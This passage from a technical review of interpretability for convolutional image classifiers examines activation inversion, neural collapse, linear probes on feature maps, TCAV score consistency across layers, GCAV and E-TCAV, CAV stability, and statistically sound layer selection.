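where Φ(x) stands for the activations of x at that layer and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. From the convolutional layers, they obtained faithful but increasingly fuzzy copies. From the fully connected layers, they obtained parts similar to the original ones in a different arrangement. A photograph of a flamingo, reconstructed from fc7, came back as several flamingos of different sizes in different places. A later study, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015),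 found much the same for VGG-16, where the fully connected layers again discarded more of the geometry.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, reached a more optimistic result with a different method. They trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from AlexNet's activations, minimising the error per pixel. The best prediction is then the average of all photographs that could have produced the activations, so any detail the activations leave uncertain comes out blurred. Reconstructions from fc6 had about twice the error of those from conv5. But even from fc8, which holds the class scores, the reconstructions had roughly the right colours, with large objects in roughly the right places.

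The two results are compatible. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search accepts any natural-looking image whose activations are close enough to the original's. At fc7, the remaining difference was about 15% of the typical distance between the activations of two photographs, and a weak trace of position could be part of that difference. Training penalised Dosovitskiy and Brox's network for every misplaced pixel, which favoured using even weak traces. The fully connected layers probably encode rough position, but in a form that has little effect on the overall pattern of activations.

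Reconstructed colours are weaker evidence of what a layer encodes. Dosovitskiy and Brox also reconstructed photographs from hand-designed features that contain no colour, and their network still often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly because it had learned what colour such things usually are. A green lawn reconstructed from fc8 may therefore mean only that the layer encodes "lawn".

Much of the loss comes from training the network for classification. When Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights to improve the reconstruction, the images reconstructed from conv5 were almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers were much better than before. The 4,096 numbers in fc6 can therefore hold far more of the image than they do after training for classification.

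*Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports the most recent measurement, made one convolutional layer at a time. The researchers took a layer's output at one position and tried to reconstruct, with a linear decoder, the small patch of input activations that the layer's filters cover there. In VGG-16 and six other networks, the R² of the reconstructions fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers with filters larger than 1×1.

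These low values overstate how much a whole convolutional layer loses. In conv5_3, each patch has 3×3×512 = 4,608 input values and the output at one position has 512, a ratio of nine to one. But most input values belong to nine overlapping patches, and the whole layer has as many outputs as inputs. At fc6 the ratio is about six to one, but a single patch covers the entire grid, so there are no overlapping patches whose outputs could preserve what is lost.

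Spiridonov and colleagues didn't test fully connected layers, but one of their findings applies to fc6. They counted the independent directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input and divided that count by the number of channels in its output. This ratio predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. Four layers of ResNet-50 with identical sizes had R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the layer with 0.85 was the one whose input varied along the fewest directions. fc6 could in principle preserve most of the variation in pool5's activations if they vary mainly along a few thousand directions, but not if they vary along many more.

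### Networks that do without the arrangement

In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) removed spatial information by randomly rearranging the values within each feature map before a convolution. They used a different rearrangement for every channel and at every training step, and did the same during testing. A filter in such a layer can still respond to how strongly each pattern occurs in the image, but it has no information about where the pattern occurs.

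An unmodified VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of images 32 pixels wide in 100 classes, classified 74.10% of the test images correctly. Accuracy was 74.07% with the last 30% of the convolutional layers shuffled, and 71.44% with seven of the 13 shuffled, a loss of 2.66 percentage points.

The small images make this less surprising. Shuffling the last seven of 13 convolutions starts at the input of conv3_3, where a unit in the middle of a standard VGG-16's grid already covers the image's full 32-pixel width. In the fifth block, the grid to shuffle would be only 2×2. On full-sized ImageNet photographs, Fan and colleagues report results only for changes to the last 2 to 10% of layers. VGG-16 did slightly better with its last convolution shuffled (73.51% compared with 72.96%), and ResNet-50 slightly worse with its last block shuffled (74.68% compared with 75.47%).

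The experiment shows that a network can learn to classify images without the spatial arrangement of activations in its later layers, but a normally trained network does rely on that arrangement. When Fan and colleagues trained VGG-16 normally and shuffled the activations in the last 30% of layers only during testing, accuracy fell from 74.10% to 23.49%. Part of the fall may have another cause, because shuffling each channel separately also breaks up combinations of features at the same position, such as fur next to an ear.

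A layer that is good enough for recognising an object can still be poor for locating it. Fan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to draw boxes around objects and shuffled its last layer before the part that predicts the boxes. Its score fell from 50% to 34%. The share of boxes with the right class stayed at about 73%, but the share with the right class but a bad position doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%.

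### What happens to differences within a class

Photographs of zebras vary not only in the animal's position but also in its age, the direction it faces and what it stands on. A classifier can discard these differences and still label the images correctly. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described an extreme form of this loss, which they called neural collapse. They kept training image classifiers after the classifiers had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and the penultimate-layer activations for each class became increasingly close to the class average.

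If the collapse were complete, every photograph x of class c would have the same activations, f(x) = μ_c. A probe would give the same output for all of them, because w · μ_c + b doesn't depend on the photograph. The probe could still detect "striped" if every zebra has stripes and no taxi does, but it couldn't detect "standing on grass", because some zebras stand on grass and others don't.

Accuracy alone could hide this failure. Suppose half the test images show zebras, 60% of them on grass, and the other half show taxis, none of them on grass. A probe that answers "grass" for every zebra and "no grass" for every taxi would be right for 60% of the zebras and all of the taxis, or 80% overall, even if the layer contained no information about the ground under any particular zebra. Testing the probe on zebras alone would reveal the problem, because it would answer "grass" every time.

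Real networks don't collapse this far, especially on new images. Razavian and colleagues fitted regressions on fc6 activations to predict a person's gender, glasses and head angle, none of which ImageNet's labels distinguish. They then moved a face's activations along the direction for one of these attributes and reconstructed the image with their pixel regressions. Moving along the glasses direction changed the area around the eyes, and moving along the head-angle direction appeared to turn the head. They warn against reading too much into this small experiment. They also used fc6, whereas collapse should be strongest one layer later, in AlexNet's penultimate layer.

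Spiridonov and colleagues' results suggest that the number of classes matters. They compared VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has ten. In the last convolutional layer, R² was 0.75 for the CIFAR-100 network and 0.98 for the CIFAR-10 network. The average difference between the networks was nearly the same with random filters in place of the trained ones, so the cause must be the activations that reach the layer. One possible explanation is partial collapse, which the study didn't test for. Activations gathered around ten points would vary along few directions and be easy to reconstruct. If so, high recoverability in a late layer may mean that earlier layers have removed most of the variety.

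### Three ways to give a feature map to a probe

A researcher who stays with the last convolutional layer still has to decide how to present its feature maps to the probe. At conv5_3 in VGG-16, there are 14×14 = 196 positions and 512 channels. Flattening gives each of the 100,352 values its own weight:

score = Σ_k Σ_p w_k(p) A_k(p) + b

Averaging first reduces each channel to its mean and needs only 512 weights:

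score = Σ_k w_k × (1/196) Σ_p A_k(p) + b

A third option applies the same 512 weights separately at every position, which produces a map of the concept:

m(p) = Σ_k w_k A_k(p) + b

Net2Vec, a method Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi published in 2018, takes this approach. It learns the weights from images in which annotators have outlined the concept, so that the map matches the outlines.

| Input to the probe | Weights at conv5_3 | Labels needed | Result |
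|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 100,352 | one per image | one score |
| Averaged | 512 | one per image | one score |
| Each position separately | 512 | outlines of the concept | 14×14 concept map |

The three are closely related. The order of the sums in the averaged probe makes no difference, so one can write it as

score = Σ_k Σ_p (w_k/196) A_k(p) + b

A probe trained on channel averages is a flattened probe in which all 196 weights for a channel are equal, w_k(p) = w_k/196. Its score is also the mean of the concept map m(p) over all positions, because the sums over channels and positions can be taken in either order. Selvaraju and colleagues swap the sums in the same way to turn the class score of a network with average pooling into a heat map. A researcher who has trained a probe on averages can therefore apply its weights at each position and get a rough concept map, without needing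 images in which the concept is outlined.

A flattened probe can fit the training images at least as well as an averaged one, because averaging is a special case of flattening. It may do worse on new images, because it has to learn about each position separately. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) trained linear classifiers on AlexNet's layers to recognise 20 kinds of object, using about 5,000 training photographs. In one version they kept only the maximum of each feature map. In another they shuffled the positions, moving all channels at a position together. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 if the classifier for each object ranks every photograph of it above all others.

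| Layer | Flattened | Maximum of each channel | Positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| conv2 | 45.3 | 40.1 | 32.9 |
| conv3 | 50.7 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| conv4 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 45.2 |
| conv5 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| fc6 | 71.7 | – | – |
| fc7 | 74.1 | – | – |

At conv3 and conv4, the classifier did better without the grid of positions. Conv3 has 13×13 positions and 384 channels, so the flattened classifier had 64,896 weights per object, about 13 for every training photograph, and it probably fitted some of them to chance patterns. At conv5, discarding the grid lowered the score by about 3 points. Fc6 did better than any version of conv5, so the fully connected layers were better to probe for recognising these objects in whole photographs.

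Agrawal and colleagues didn't test averages, but the shuffled column gives a cautious estimate of how well they would do. Once the positions are random, weighting one position more than another doesn't help a classifier, and equal weights amount to averaging. A classifier trained directly on averages would probably do somewhat better, because it wouldn't have to learn equal weights from 5,000 photographs. They also tested object detection, in which the classifier scores many cropped regions and must give the highest score to the crop that fits the object. Taking the maximum of each channel at conv5 lowered the detection score from 47.6 to 25.4.

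Averaging is a particular problem for small objects. If a wheel fills 4 of the 196 positions and raises the concept map by 10 at each of them, it raises the average by only 0.2, which ordinary variation in the background can hide. A researcher with a concept map can instead check whether the map is positive at any position.

That rule can even succeed where every flattened linear probe fails. In the earlier example with four tiny images, no such probe could detect a vertical and a horizontal edge at the same place. But the map m = v + h − 1.5, computed separately at each of the two positions, is positive somewhere in images A and B and nowhere in C and D. The rule can tell the pairs apart because checking for a positive value at any position is a non-linear step, which a flattened linear probe lacks.

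Averaged channels can also contain some information about position, even though averaging treats all positions alike. A convolution uses the same weights everywhere, but VGG-16 pads the edges of the image with zeros, and a filter next to the edge receives some of them. Later layers can use these zeros to detect that the edge is near. At conv5_3, the receptive fields are 196 pixels wide, so at all but four of the 196 positions they extend past the edge of a 224-pixel image. A channel could therefore learn to respond to stripes only near the left edge, and its average would show that the stripes are on the left. Md Amirul Islam and colleagues reported in 2021 that a network with global average pooling can learn to identify which part of a larger canvas contains a small image.

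### When a concept has a place in the image

A flattened probe can learn that a concept belongs in one part of the image even when the researcher doesn't intend it. Nicolson and colleagues, who found that a CAV can represent "stripes on the left", offer a simple way to check. They arrange the entries of the CAV v back into the layer's grid and compute the length of the part at each position:

s(p) = √(Σ_k v_k(p)²)

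If a CAV's weights are much larger in one area of the feature map than elsewhere, the CAV depends mainly on that area. A CAV from averaged feature maps has the same weights at every position. In flattened CAVs from ImageNet photographs, the size of the weights depended on where the concept appeared in the examples. When Nicolson and colleagues greyed out parts of the photographs so that stripes appeared only at the edges or only in the middle, the weights were largest in the corresponding part of the feature map. With stripes in all parts of the image, the size of the weights was even on average over many training runs, though a single CAV could still favour some positions by chance.

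A CAV's dependence on position can be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which one class was "striped triangles on the left". The TCAV scores for "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" were high, but the scores for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random directions. Comparing a concept's left and right CAVs can therefore test whether its position matters to a class, which a CAV from averaged feature maps can't do directly.

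They also tested this on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin. Some of these photographs have dark borders, or dark corners caused by the instrument's round opening, and a network might wrongly learn to use them. The researchers trained CAVs for each of these two concepts on 70 example images. The CAVs were less accurate in the later layers, where s was also less concentrated at the edges of the image. The researchers think this is because both concepts are defined by their location. For such concepts, an earlier layer with a finer grid may be a better choice than the last convolutional one.

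For dark borders, s was high mainly at the top of the image, which suggested that the examples showed them mostly on that side. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the images horizontally and vertically and retrained the CAVs. Accuracy improved, but s remained uneven, so bias in the examples wasn't the only cause. They conclude that the network itself represents dark borders differently on different sides of the image.

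## Does a concept's measured importance depend on the layer?

TCAV scores are meant to show whether a network uses a concept, not only whether a layer encodes it. Researchers can compute them at any layer, but the scores for the same network, concept and class often differ between layers.

Kim and colleagues found that a concept's measured importance varied between layers of GoogLeNet. "Striped" already affected the zebra score in the earlier layers they tested, while a concept for people's race affected the "ping-pong ball" score more strongly in layers closer to the output. For these comparisons, they trained each CAV against related concepts instead of random images, so the "striped" CAV pointed away from other patterns as well as towards stripes.

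At mixed4a, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras. The significance test, which compares scores from many training runs, removed this result as spurious. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always had the highest score. The test can therefore identify a score that depends on the choice of counterexamples, but it can't resolve a conflict between the scores at two layers if both pass.

### When are CAVs from two layers equivalent?

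Nicolson and colleagues give a strict definition. Let a be the activations at an earlier layer and T the part of the network that turns them into the activations of a later layer. Let u be the concept's CAV at the earlier layer and v its CAV at the later one. The CAVs are consistent if, for every image,

T(a + u) = T(a) + v

A step along u in the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as a step along v in the later layer.

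They prove that consistent CAVs can exist only if T has the form

T(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where M is a matrix, b is a constant vector, and g repeats itself after every step of u, so that g(a + u) = g(a). Their proof uses calculus, but there is a shorter way to see why. Choose any matrix M that turns u into v, and define g(a) as T(a) − Ma, which makes b zero. Then

g(a + u) = T(a) + v − Ma − v = g(a)

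A purely linear T meets the condition, with v = Mu. But most layers also set negative values to zero, so the condition fails. For example, a step of 1 raises a unit's output from 2 to 3 if its value starts at 2, leaves the output at 0 if the value starts at −3, and raises it from 0 to 0.5 if the value starts at −0.5. The matching entry of v would have to be 1, 0 and 0.5 at once. A network could in principle repeat itself along a CAV in a way that meets the condition, but Nicolson and colleagues consider this unlikely.

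They also measured how far real CAVs are from being consistent, using steps of about 1% of the typical length of the activation vector. The error is the distance between the two sides of the definition:

‖T(a + u) − (T(a) + v)‖

For "striped" near the end of a ResNet-50, the error stayed above zero even for a vector v optimised to minimise it. The error was larger for the ordinary CAV, and larger still for CAVs trained on random images. The "striped" CAVs at different layers are therefore related but not equivalent.

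### How both layers can be right

Exact consistency is more than two TCAV scores need in order to agree, because only the sign of each image's sensitivity counts. Write h for the part of the network between the later layer and the class score. By the chain rule, the sensitivities at the two layers are

earlier layer: ∇h(T(a)) · J(a)u

later layer: ∇h(T(a)) · v

where J(a) is the matrix of derivatives of T at a. The only difference is that the later layer has v where the earlier one has J(a)u, the form in which a small step along u arrives at the later layer. J(a)u can change from image to image, while v is fixed.

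A tiny network shows how far apart the scores can be. The earlier layer has one value, s, for the strength of the stripes in an image. The later layer computes two values from it, and the class score combines them:

p = s

r = max(0, s − 2)

score = p − 2r

Suppose the striped examples all have s = 3 and the counterexamples all have s = 0. Then the CAV in the earlier layer points towards larger s. In the later layer, the striped examples are at (3, 1) and the counterexamples are at (0, 0), so the CAV points along (3, 1).

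For a class whose images all have s = 2.5, a small step ε in the earlier layer raises both p and r by ε, so the score changes by ε − 2ε = −ε. A step of the form (3ε, ε) in the later layer changes the score by 3ε − 2ε = +ε. The TCAV score is therefore 0 at the earlier layer and 1 at the later one.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things under the same label, "striped." The earlier layer's score measures the effect of making fairly strong stripes slightly stronger, while the later layer's score measures the effect of a step along the whole difference between striped and plain images.

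In real networks, CAVs from different layers may also represent different aspects of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that push a layer's activations along a CAV. For "car", the images from earlier layers of ResNet-50 contained box-like shapes, while those from later layers contained recognisable parts of cars. This is a visual impression from selected examples, but it fits the snake experiment, in which the probes seemed to detect skin textures in early layers and whole snakes in later ones.

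### How often do layers disagree?

Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a collection of artificial images, to test TCAV against known answers. Each image shows four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture, and classes such as "solid red squares" depend only on these properties. A small convolutional network with six layers reached 99.98% validation accuracy on the standard version.

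Probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer analysed. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV scores for "cross" suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. A cross can't make an image more likely to contain a solid red square, so the positive result is misleading about what the network relies on, even if it correctly describes the effect of a small step along that CAV.

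They found a similar problem in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At the fifteenth of its sixteen blocks, "striped" positively influenced "tiger" and "leopard", but results from earlier layers suggested that these classes weren't sensitive to stripes. The probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested, so accuracy was no reason to prefer one layer's result.

To find out how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues calculated a consistency score for each pair of a class and a concept:

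C = |2m − 1|

Here m is the share of layers where the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, which is usually close to 0.5. C is 1 if the direction of the influence is the same in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split between the two directions.

| | Elements | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
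| Pairs with a score below 0.2 | 38 (6%) | 7 (7%) |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or lower | 158 (23%) | 13 (14%) |

With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that six layers point one way and two the other. If each layer pointed up or down at random, the average score would be about 0.27, so the measured agreement is well above chance. But a one in seven chance of serious disagreement is still high for an individual result.

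The ImageNet figures probably understate the problem for the network as a whole. They cover only blocks eight to fifteen, and neighbouring ResNet blocks share much of their activations through skip connections. The score also compares only significant results, so it leaves out cases like "striped" and "tiger", where a concept matters at one layer and has no measurable effect at others.

TCAV scores can agree across layers without being correct. Nicolson and colleagues studied a melanoma classifier and got similar scores at many layers for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. But the probes, trained against random images, were only 50 to 65% accurate. When they used photographs without the feature as counterexamples, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. However, CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most alike. They concluded that neither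 set of CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

Rulers appear in some of the skin photographs, and the score suggested that they had a positive influence on the melanoma prediction at the twelfth block but a negative one at the sixteenth. The probes at these two blocks differed in accuracy by less than 1%.

### Why the score is all or nothing at the end of the network

The result for rulers has a further complication, because the sixteenth block is the last in a ResNet-50. TCAV scores behave differently there. Take the penultimate layer first. The class score is a weighted sum of its activations,

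h(a) = w · a + b

so the gradient ∇h(a) is w for every image. The sensitivity to a concept with CAV v is therefore

S(x) = w · v

which doesn't depend on the image x at all. If w · v is positive, a step along the CAV raises the class score for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The result would be the same with photographs of taxis in place of the zebras.

The same holds for the last convolutional output if only averaging and a linear layer come after it. With P positions in the grid, the class score is

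h = Σ_k w_k × (1/P) Σ_p A_k(p) + b

and its derivative with respect to any A_k(p) is w_k/P. For a CAV with entries v_k(p), the sensitivity is

S(x) = Σ_k w_k × (1/P) Σ_p v_k(p)

which is again the same for all images. This covers the last block of a ResNet-50, but not conv5_3 in VGG-16, because non-linear steps follow in fc6 and fc7. The derivation also assumes that h is the class score. If a researcher uses the softmax probability instead, the gradient depends on the scores of all the other classes, and the sensitivity can differ between images.

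For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues left the last convolutional layer out of their main experiments. Their scores for rulers at the sixteenth block are averages over 30 CAVs, each of which can only score 0 or 1. An average of 0.4 would mean the step raised the melanoma score for 12 of the 30 CAVs. It would measure how much the CAVs vary between training runs, but not the share of melanomas in which the concept matters.

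The same effect may explain part of what Kim and colleagues saw near GoogLeNet's output. The network's last module, mixed5b, also feeds directly into averaging and a linear layer, which pushes each CAV's score to one extreme or the other. A concept can therefore appear to gain influence in the last module just because intermediate scores are no longer possible there.

### Merging the layers into one CAV

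He and colleagues treat the disagreement between layers as a defect that a better CAV should remove. In GoogLeNet, they found that "dotted", "striped" and "zigzagged" all had high scores for "zebra" at mixed4e, so a researcher who picked that layer could not have told which pattern mattered. Their method, GCAV, combines the CAVs from all selected layers in three stages:

1. A separate autoencoder for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs, so that the CAVs from all layers have the same length. For GoogLeNet, this is 4,096 numbers.
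2. Another network moves the compressed CAVs for one concept closer together and away from CAVs trained on random images.
3. A fusion network combines them into one vector. The decoder half of each autoencoder then expands this vector again to fit its layer, where the researcher computes the TCAV score as usual.

The result is one compressed vector but still a different CAV at each layer, so it doesn't contradict the proof by Nicolson and colleagues. The training of the fusion network minimises

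λ_var × (variance of the TCAV scores across layers) + λ_cons × (1 − cosine similarity)

where the similarity term keeps each expanded CAV close to the one that went into the fusion. He and colleagues give the variance three times the weight of the similarity. They tested the method on three networks trained on ImageNet, with 50 images for each concept. The table gives the mean TCAV score for "zebra" and its standard deviation across layers.

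| Network | Method | Dotted | Striped | Zigzagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ordinary CAVs | 0.46 ± 0.22 | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 0.65 ± 0.23 |
| GoogLeNet | GCAV | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| ResNet50V2 | ordinary CAVs | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.07 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| ResNet50V2 | GCAV | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.05 |
| MobileNetV2 | ordinary CAVs | 0.48 ± 0.13 | 0.60 ± 0.15 | 0.62 ± 0.10 |
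| MobileNetV2 | GCAV | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |

In GoogLeNet, the scores vary much less across layers and "striped" is clearly ahead. In the other two networks, "zigzagged" scores at least as high as "striped" with GCAV, although zebras have stripes. GCAV made the scores in these two networks more stable but no better at identifying the pattern.

The reduced variation is also weak evidence that GCAV has found a concept's true importance, because the training directly minimises that variation. When He and colleagues gave both terms equal weight, the standard deviation for "striped" in GoogLeNet was 0.172. With three times more weight on similarity, it was 0.192, slightly above the 0.185 of ordinary CAVs. The mean score also changed with the weights, from 0.70 to more than 0.80. When they removed the terms that keep the CAVs close to the originals, the scores were about 0.5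 at every layer, which is consistent but gives no information about the concept.

GCAV seems harder to manipulate. He and colleagues altered the example images of "dotted" so that their activations at mixed5a resembled those of striped images. The ordinary TCAV score for "zebra" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. They report this for only one concept and one class, but the benefit isn't an automatic consequence of the variance term.

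### Using the penultimate layer as a stand-in

A different response, proposed in *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026), is to compute the TCAV score at the penultimate layer and use it for any of the last five layers. The paper states the result for linear outputs as a theorem and uses it to save time. At the penultimate layer, the score requires only the sign of w · v, so it can be computed without gradients or running images of the class through the network.

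Their preferred CAV is a difference between average activations, much like the one that Schmalwasser and colleagues use. It varied less between training runs than the CAV from a support vector machine in most of their tests. To check whether the penultimate layer can stand in for an earlier one, they averaged

1 − |TCAV at the earlier layer − TCAV at the penultimate layer|

over pairs of a class and a concept. The value is 1 if the scores are identical. The experiments covered 28 concepts and 50 such pairs, including a few from a text classifier. These are the results for ResNet-50:

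| Block | Faces | Skin lesions | Artificial shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (last) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

Across ResNet-50, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, 45 of the 60 values for the difference-of-averages CAV are above 0.75. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the final block of a network generally agrees with the penultimate layer.

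Block 16 agrees almost perfectly with the penultimate layer mainly because only averaging separates them. Averaging the difference between two sets of feature maps gives the same result as taking the difference between their averages, so the two layers must produce the same TCAV score when the example images are the same. A support vector machine can find different directions before and after averaging, so its agreement can fall below 1 even at this block.

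DenseNet-121 is a better test because a non-linear step separates its last convolutional layer from the averaging. For faces, the agreement at that layer was only 0.200, compared with 0.999 one layer earlier. So even a layer very close to the output can give nearly the opposite answer.

For ImageNet, the agreement in ResNet-50 falls quickly. At block 12 it is 0.244, which means the scores differ by 0.756 on average. Two scores can differ by more than 0.5 only if they lie on opposite sides of 0.5, and an average gap this large means that more than half of the pairs do. The exact values are uncertain because the ImageNet test used only "striped" and a few animal classes. Aslam and colleagues recommend a support vector machine for such data, but even with one, the agreement at block 12 was below 0.5, the value a layer would reach if all its scores were an uninformative 0.5.

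Their method was also only modestly faster, taking 12 to 32% less time than ordinary TCAV in tests on the face photographs. The larger savings were mostly at layers further from the output.

The chain rule gives a reason to doubt that agreement among late layers tells us anything about early ones. Few non-linear steps separate two late layers, so a step along a CAV in one produces nearly the same change in the other for every image. Between the first stage of a ResNet-50 and its penultimate layer, the step passes through about a dozen blocks, and each can change it differently for different images. The ResNet-50 results are consistent with this for three of the four image collections, where agreement declines with the distance between layers. Aslam and colleagues restrict their method to the end of the network for this reason. Their ResNet-50 comparisons go no further back than the twelfth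 block, so high agreement in them can't justify skipping the early layers.

### How stable are the CAVs themselves?

Some of the differences between layers may have nothing to do with how the network uses a concept. If the CAV at one layer changes direction whenever the researcher retrains the probe, the TCAV score will change too. Mikriukov and colleagues measured this in three image classifiers and three object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects. They trained 15 CAVs for each concept and layer and defined stability as

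stability = F1 × average cosine similarity between the CAVs

F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the concept's images that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each probe had to distinguish one concept from two others. With equal numbers of test images for each concept, a probe that labels every image positive has an F1 of 0.5, so scores near 0.5 don't show that a probe can recognise the concept.

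Mikriukov and colleagues used stripes, zigzags and dots as concepts for the classifiers, and heads, torsos and legs for the detectors. They cut the body parts out of photographs and placed them on random noise. The table gives the stability of CAVs trained on flattened activations at the layers they examined.

| Network | Task | Earliest layer | Most stable layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
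| YOLOv5 | detection | 0.199 | 0.626 (8th of 10) | 0.513 |
| Faster R-CNN | detection | 0.145 | 0.647 (10th of 10) | 0.647 |
| SSD | detection | 0.136 | 0.712 (10th of 10) | 0.712 |
| ResNet-50 | classification | 0.520 | 0.689 (4th of 7) | 0.626 |
| SqueezeNet | classification | 0.479 | 0.752 (6th of 7) | 0.731 |
| EfficientNet | classification | 0.291 | 0.816 (6th of 7) | 0.625 |

Stability was lowest at the earliest layer in all six networks, but in four of them it peaked before the last layer. It was low at the start of the detectors because the probes barely recognised the concepts, with F1 between 0.54 and 0.58, and the CAVs from different runs had cosine similarities of only 0.24 to 0.35.

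Averaging each feature map before training the probe largely removes the variation between runs. At the earliest layer of all three detectors, it raised the cosine similarity to at least 0.96, which in YOLOv5 increased the stability from 0.199 to 0.732. For ResNet-50, the similarity of averaged CAVs was highest at the earliest layer (0.969) and lowest at the last (0.869). But recognition was worse at the earliest layer, with an F1 of 0.668 compared with 0.960 at the last, so an early CAV can be very repeatable and still represent the concept poorly.

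A third option, averaging over the channels and keeping only the positions, gave the lowest stability overall. Its CAVs were often similar from run to run, but the probes distinguished the concepts poorly, which suggests that the combination of channels matters more than location for these concepts.

Mikriukov and colleagues found the body parts by searching for recurring patterns in three layers of the detector YOLOv5, and the flattened probes for that network had their highest F1 at one of those layers. Part of the peak may therefore reflect how they selected the images. The number of examples also affects stability. They recommend at least 40 to 60 per concept, and in most cases stability was only slightly better with 80.

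TCAV scores can also be unstable because TCAV multiplies the CAV by a gradient, which can change a lot when the image changes very little. Mikriukov and colleagues compared ordinary gradients in ResNet-50 and YOLOv5 with gradients averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image. They found that gradients were less stable in shallow layers and recommend averaging them there. If an early layer and a late one give different TCAV scores, a researcher should therefore rule out an unstable CAV and an unstable gradient before concluding that the concept's influence changes with depth.

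## How can the layer be chosen by measurement?

Many researchers still choose a layer by rule of thumb. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, probes 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars, all in the first block of ResNet-50's last stage. It does so on the grounds that the later parts of a network often hold most of the information about objects. This is a sensible guess, but the best layer can differ between concepts, and finding it takes little extra work.

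### The layer sweep

The most direct method is a layer sweep, which compares the same kind of probe at every candidate layer:

1. Divide the labelled images into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run every image through the network once and store the activations of all candidate layers.
3. Train one probe per layer on the training images, preparing the activations in the same way each time.
4. Choose the layer whose probe does best on the validation images.
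5. Measure the accuracy of that probe on the test images, once, and report it along with the depth profile.

A sweep across layers takes little storage if the researcher averages each feature map. VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers have 4,224 channels, so their averages take up about 17 kilobytes per image, compared with 54 megabytes for the flattened activations.

Related images should stay together in either the training set or the test set. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) examines a network that recognises individual animals, and includes probes for an animal's sex. In tests on jaguars and polar bears, the researchers held out all the images of one animal or one zoo. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by recognising a particular jaguar from the training set.

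The best layer can also depend on the type of probe. Spiridonov and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a probe should be as simple or as powerful as possible, and a more powerful probe may detect a concept at an earlier layer. In the animal study, two common linear probes, logistic regression and the support vector machine, gave nearly the same profile. A direction computed as a difference of averages was much worse at detecting the concept.

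Some researchers also choose the layer by a different score, the probe's accuracy minus that of a probe trained on random control labels. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) computes this score at every layer of an AlphaZero network trained on the board game Hex.

### Why the best layer looks better than it is

The highest validation accuracy among the layers usually overestimates that layer's accuracy on new data. Each measured accuracy depends partly on chance, and choosing the highest one favours layers whose measurements came out too high.

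Suppose a concept is equally readable at every layer, and each probe would be right for 80% of all possible images. The table shows the average measured accuracy of the layer that scores highest, if the probes make their errors independently.

| Validation images | Best of 5 layers | Best of 13 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88% | 91% |
| 200 | 83% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 82% |

*Probing the Probes* evaluates its probes on 200 images. If the probes' errors were independent, picking the best of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers on a set that size would make 80% accuracy look like 85%. In practice the bias is smaller, because the probes are all tested on the same images and those on neighbouring layers tend to get the same ones wrong. Measuring the chosen layer's accuracy on the separate test set removes the bias, provided the researcher doesn't pick another layer after seeing the result.

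A test set corrects the reported accuracy but not the choice of layer. In the illustration, all the layers are equally good, so the winner is arbitrary. To find out whether one layer is better than another, a researcher can count the images on which their probes disagree. Suppose the probe at conv4_3 is right and the one at conv3_3 is wrong on 12 of 200 images, and the reverse is true on 6. Conv4_3 then leads by 3 percentage points, but if the two probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time.

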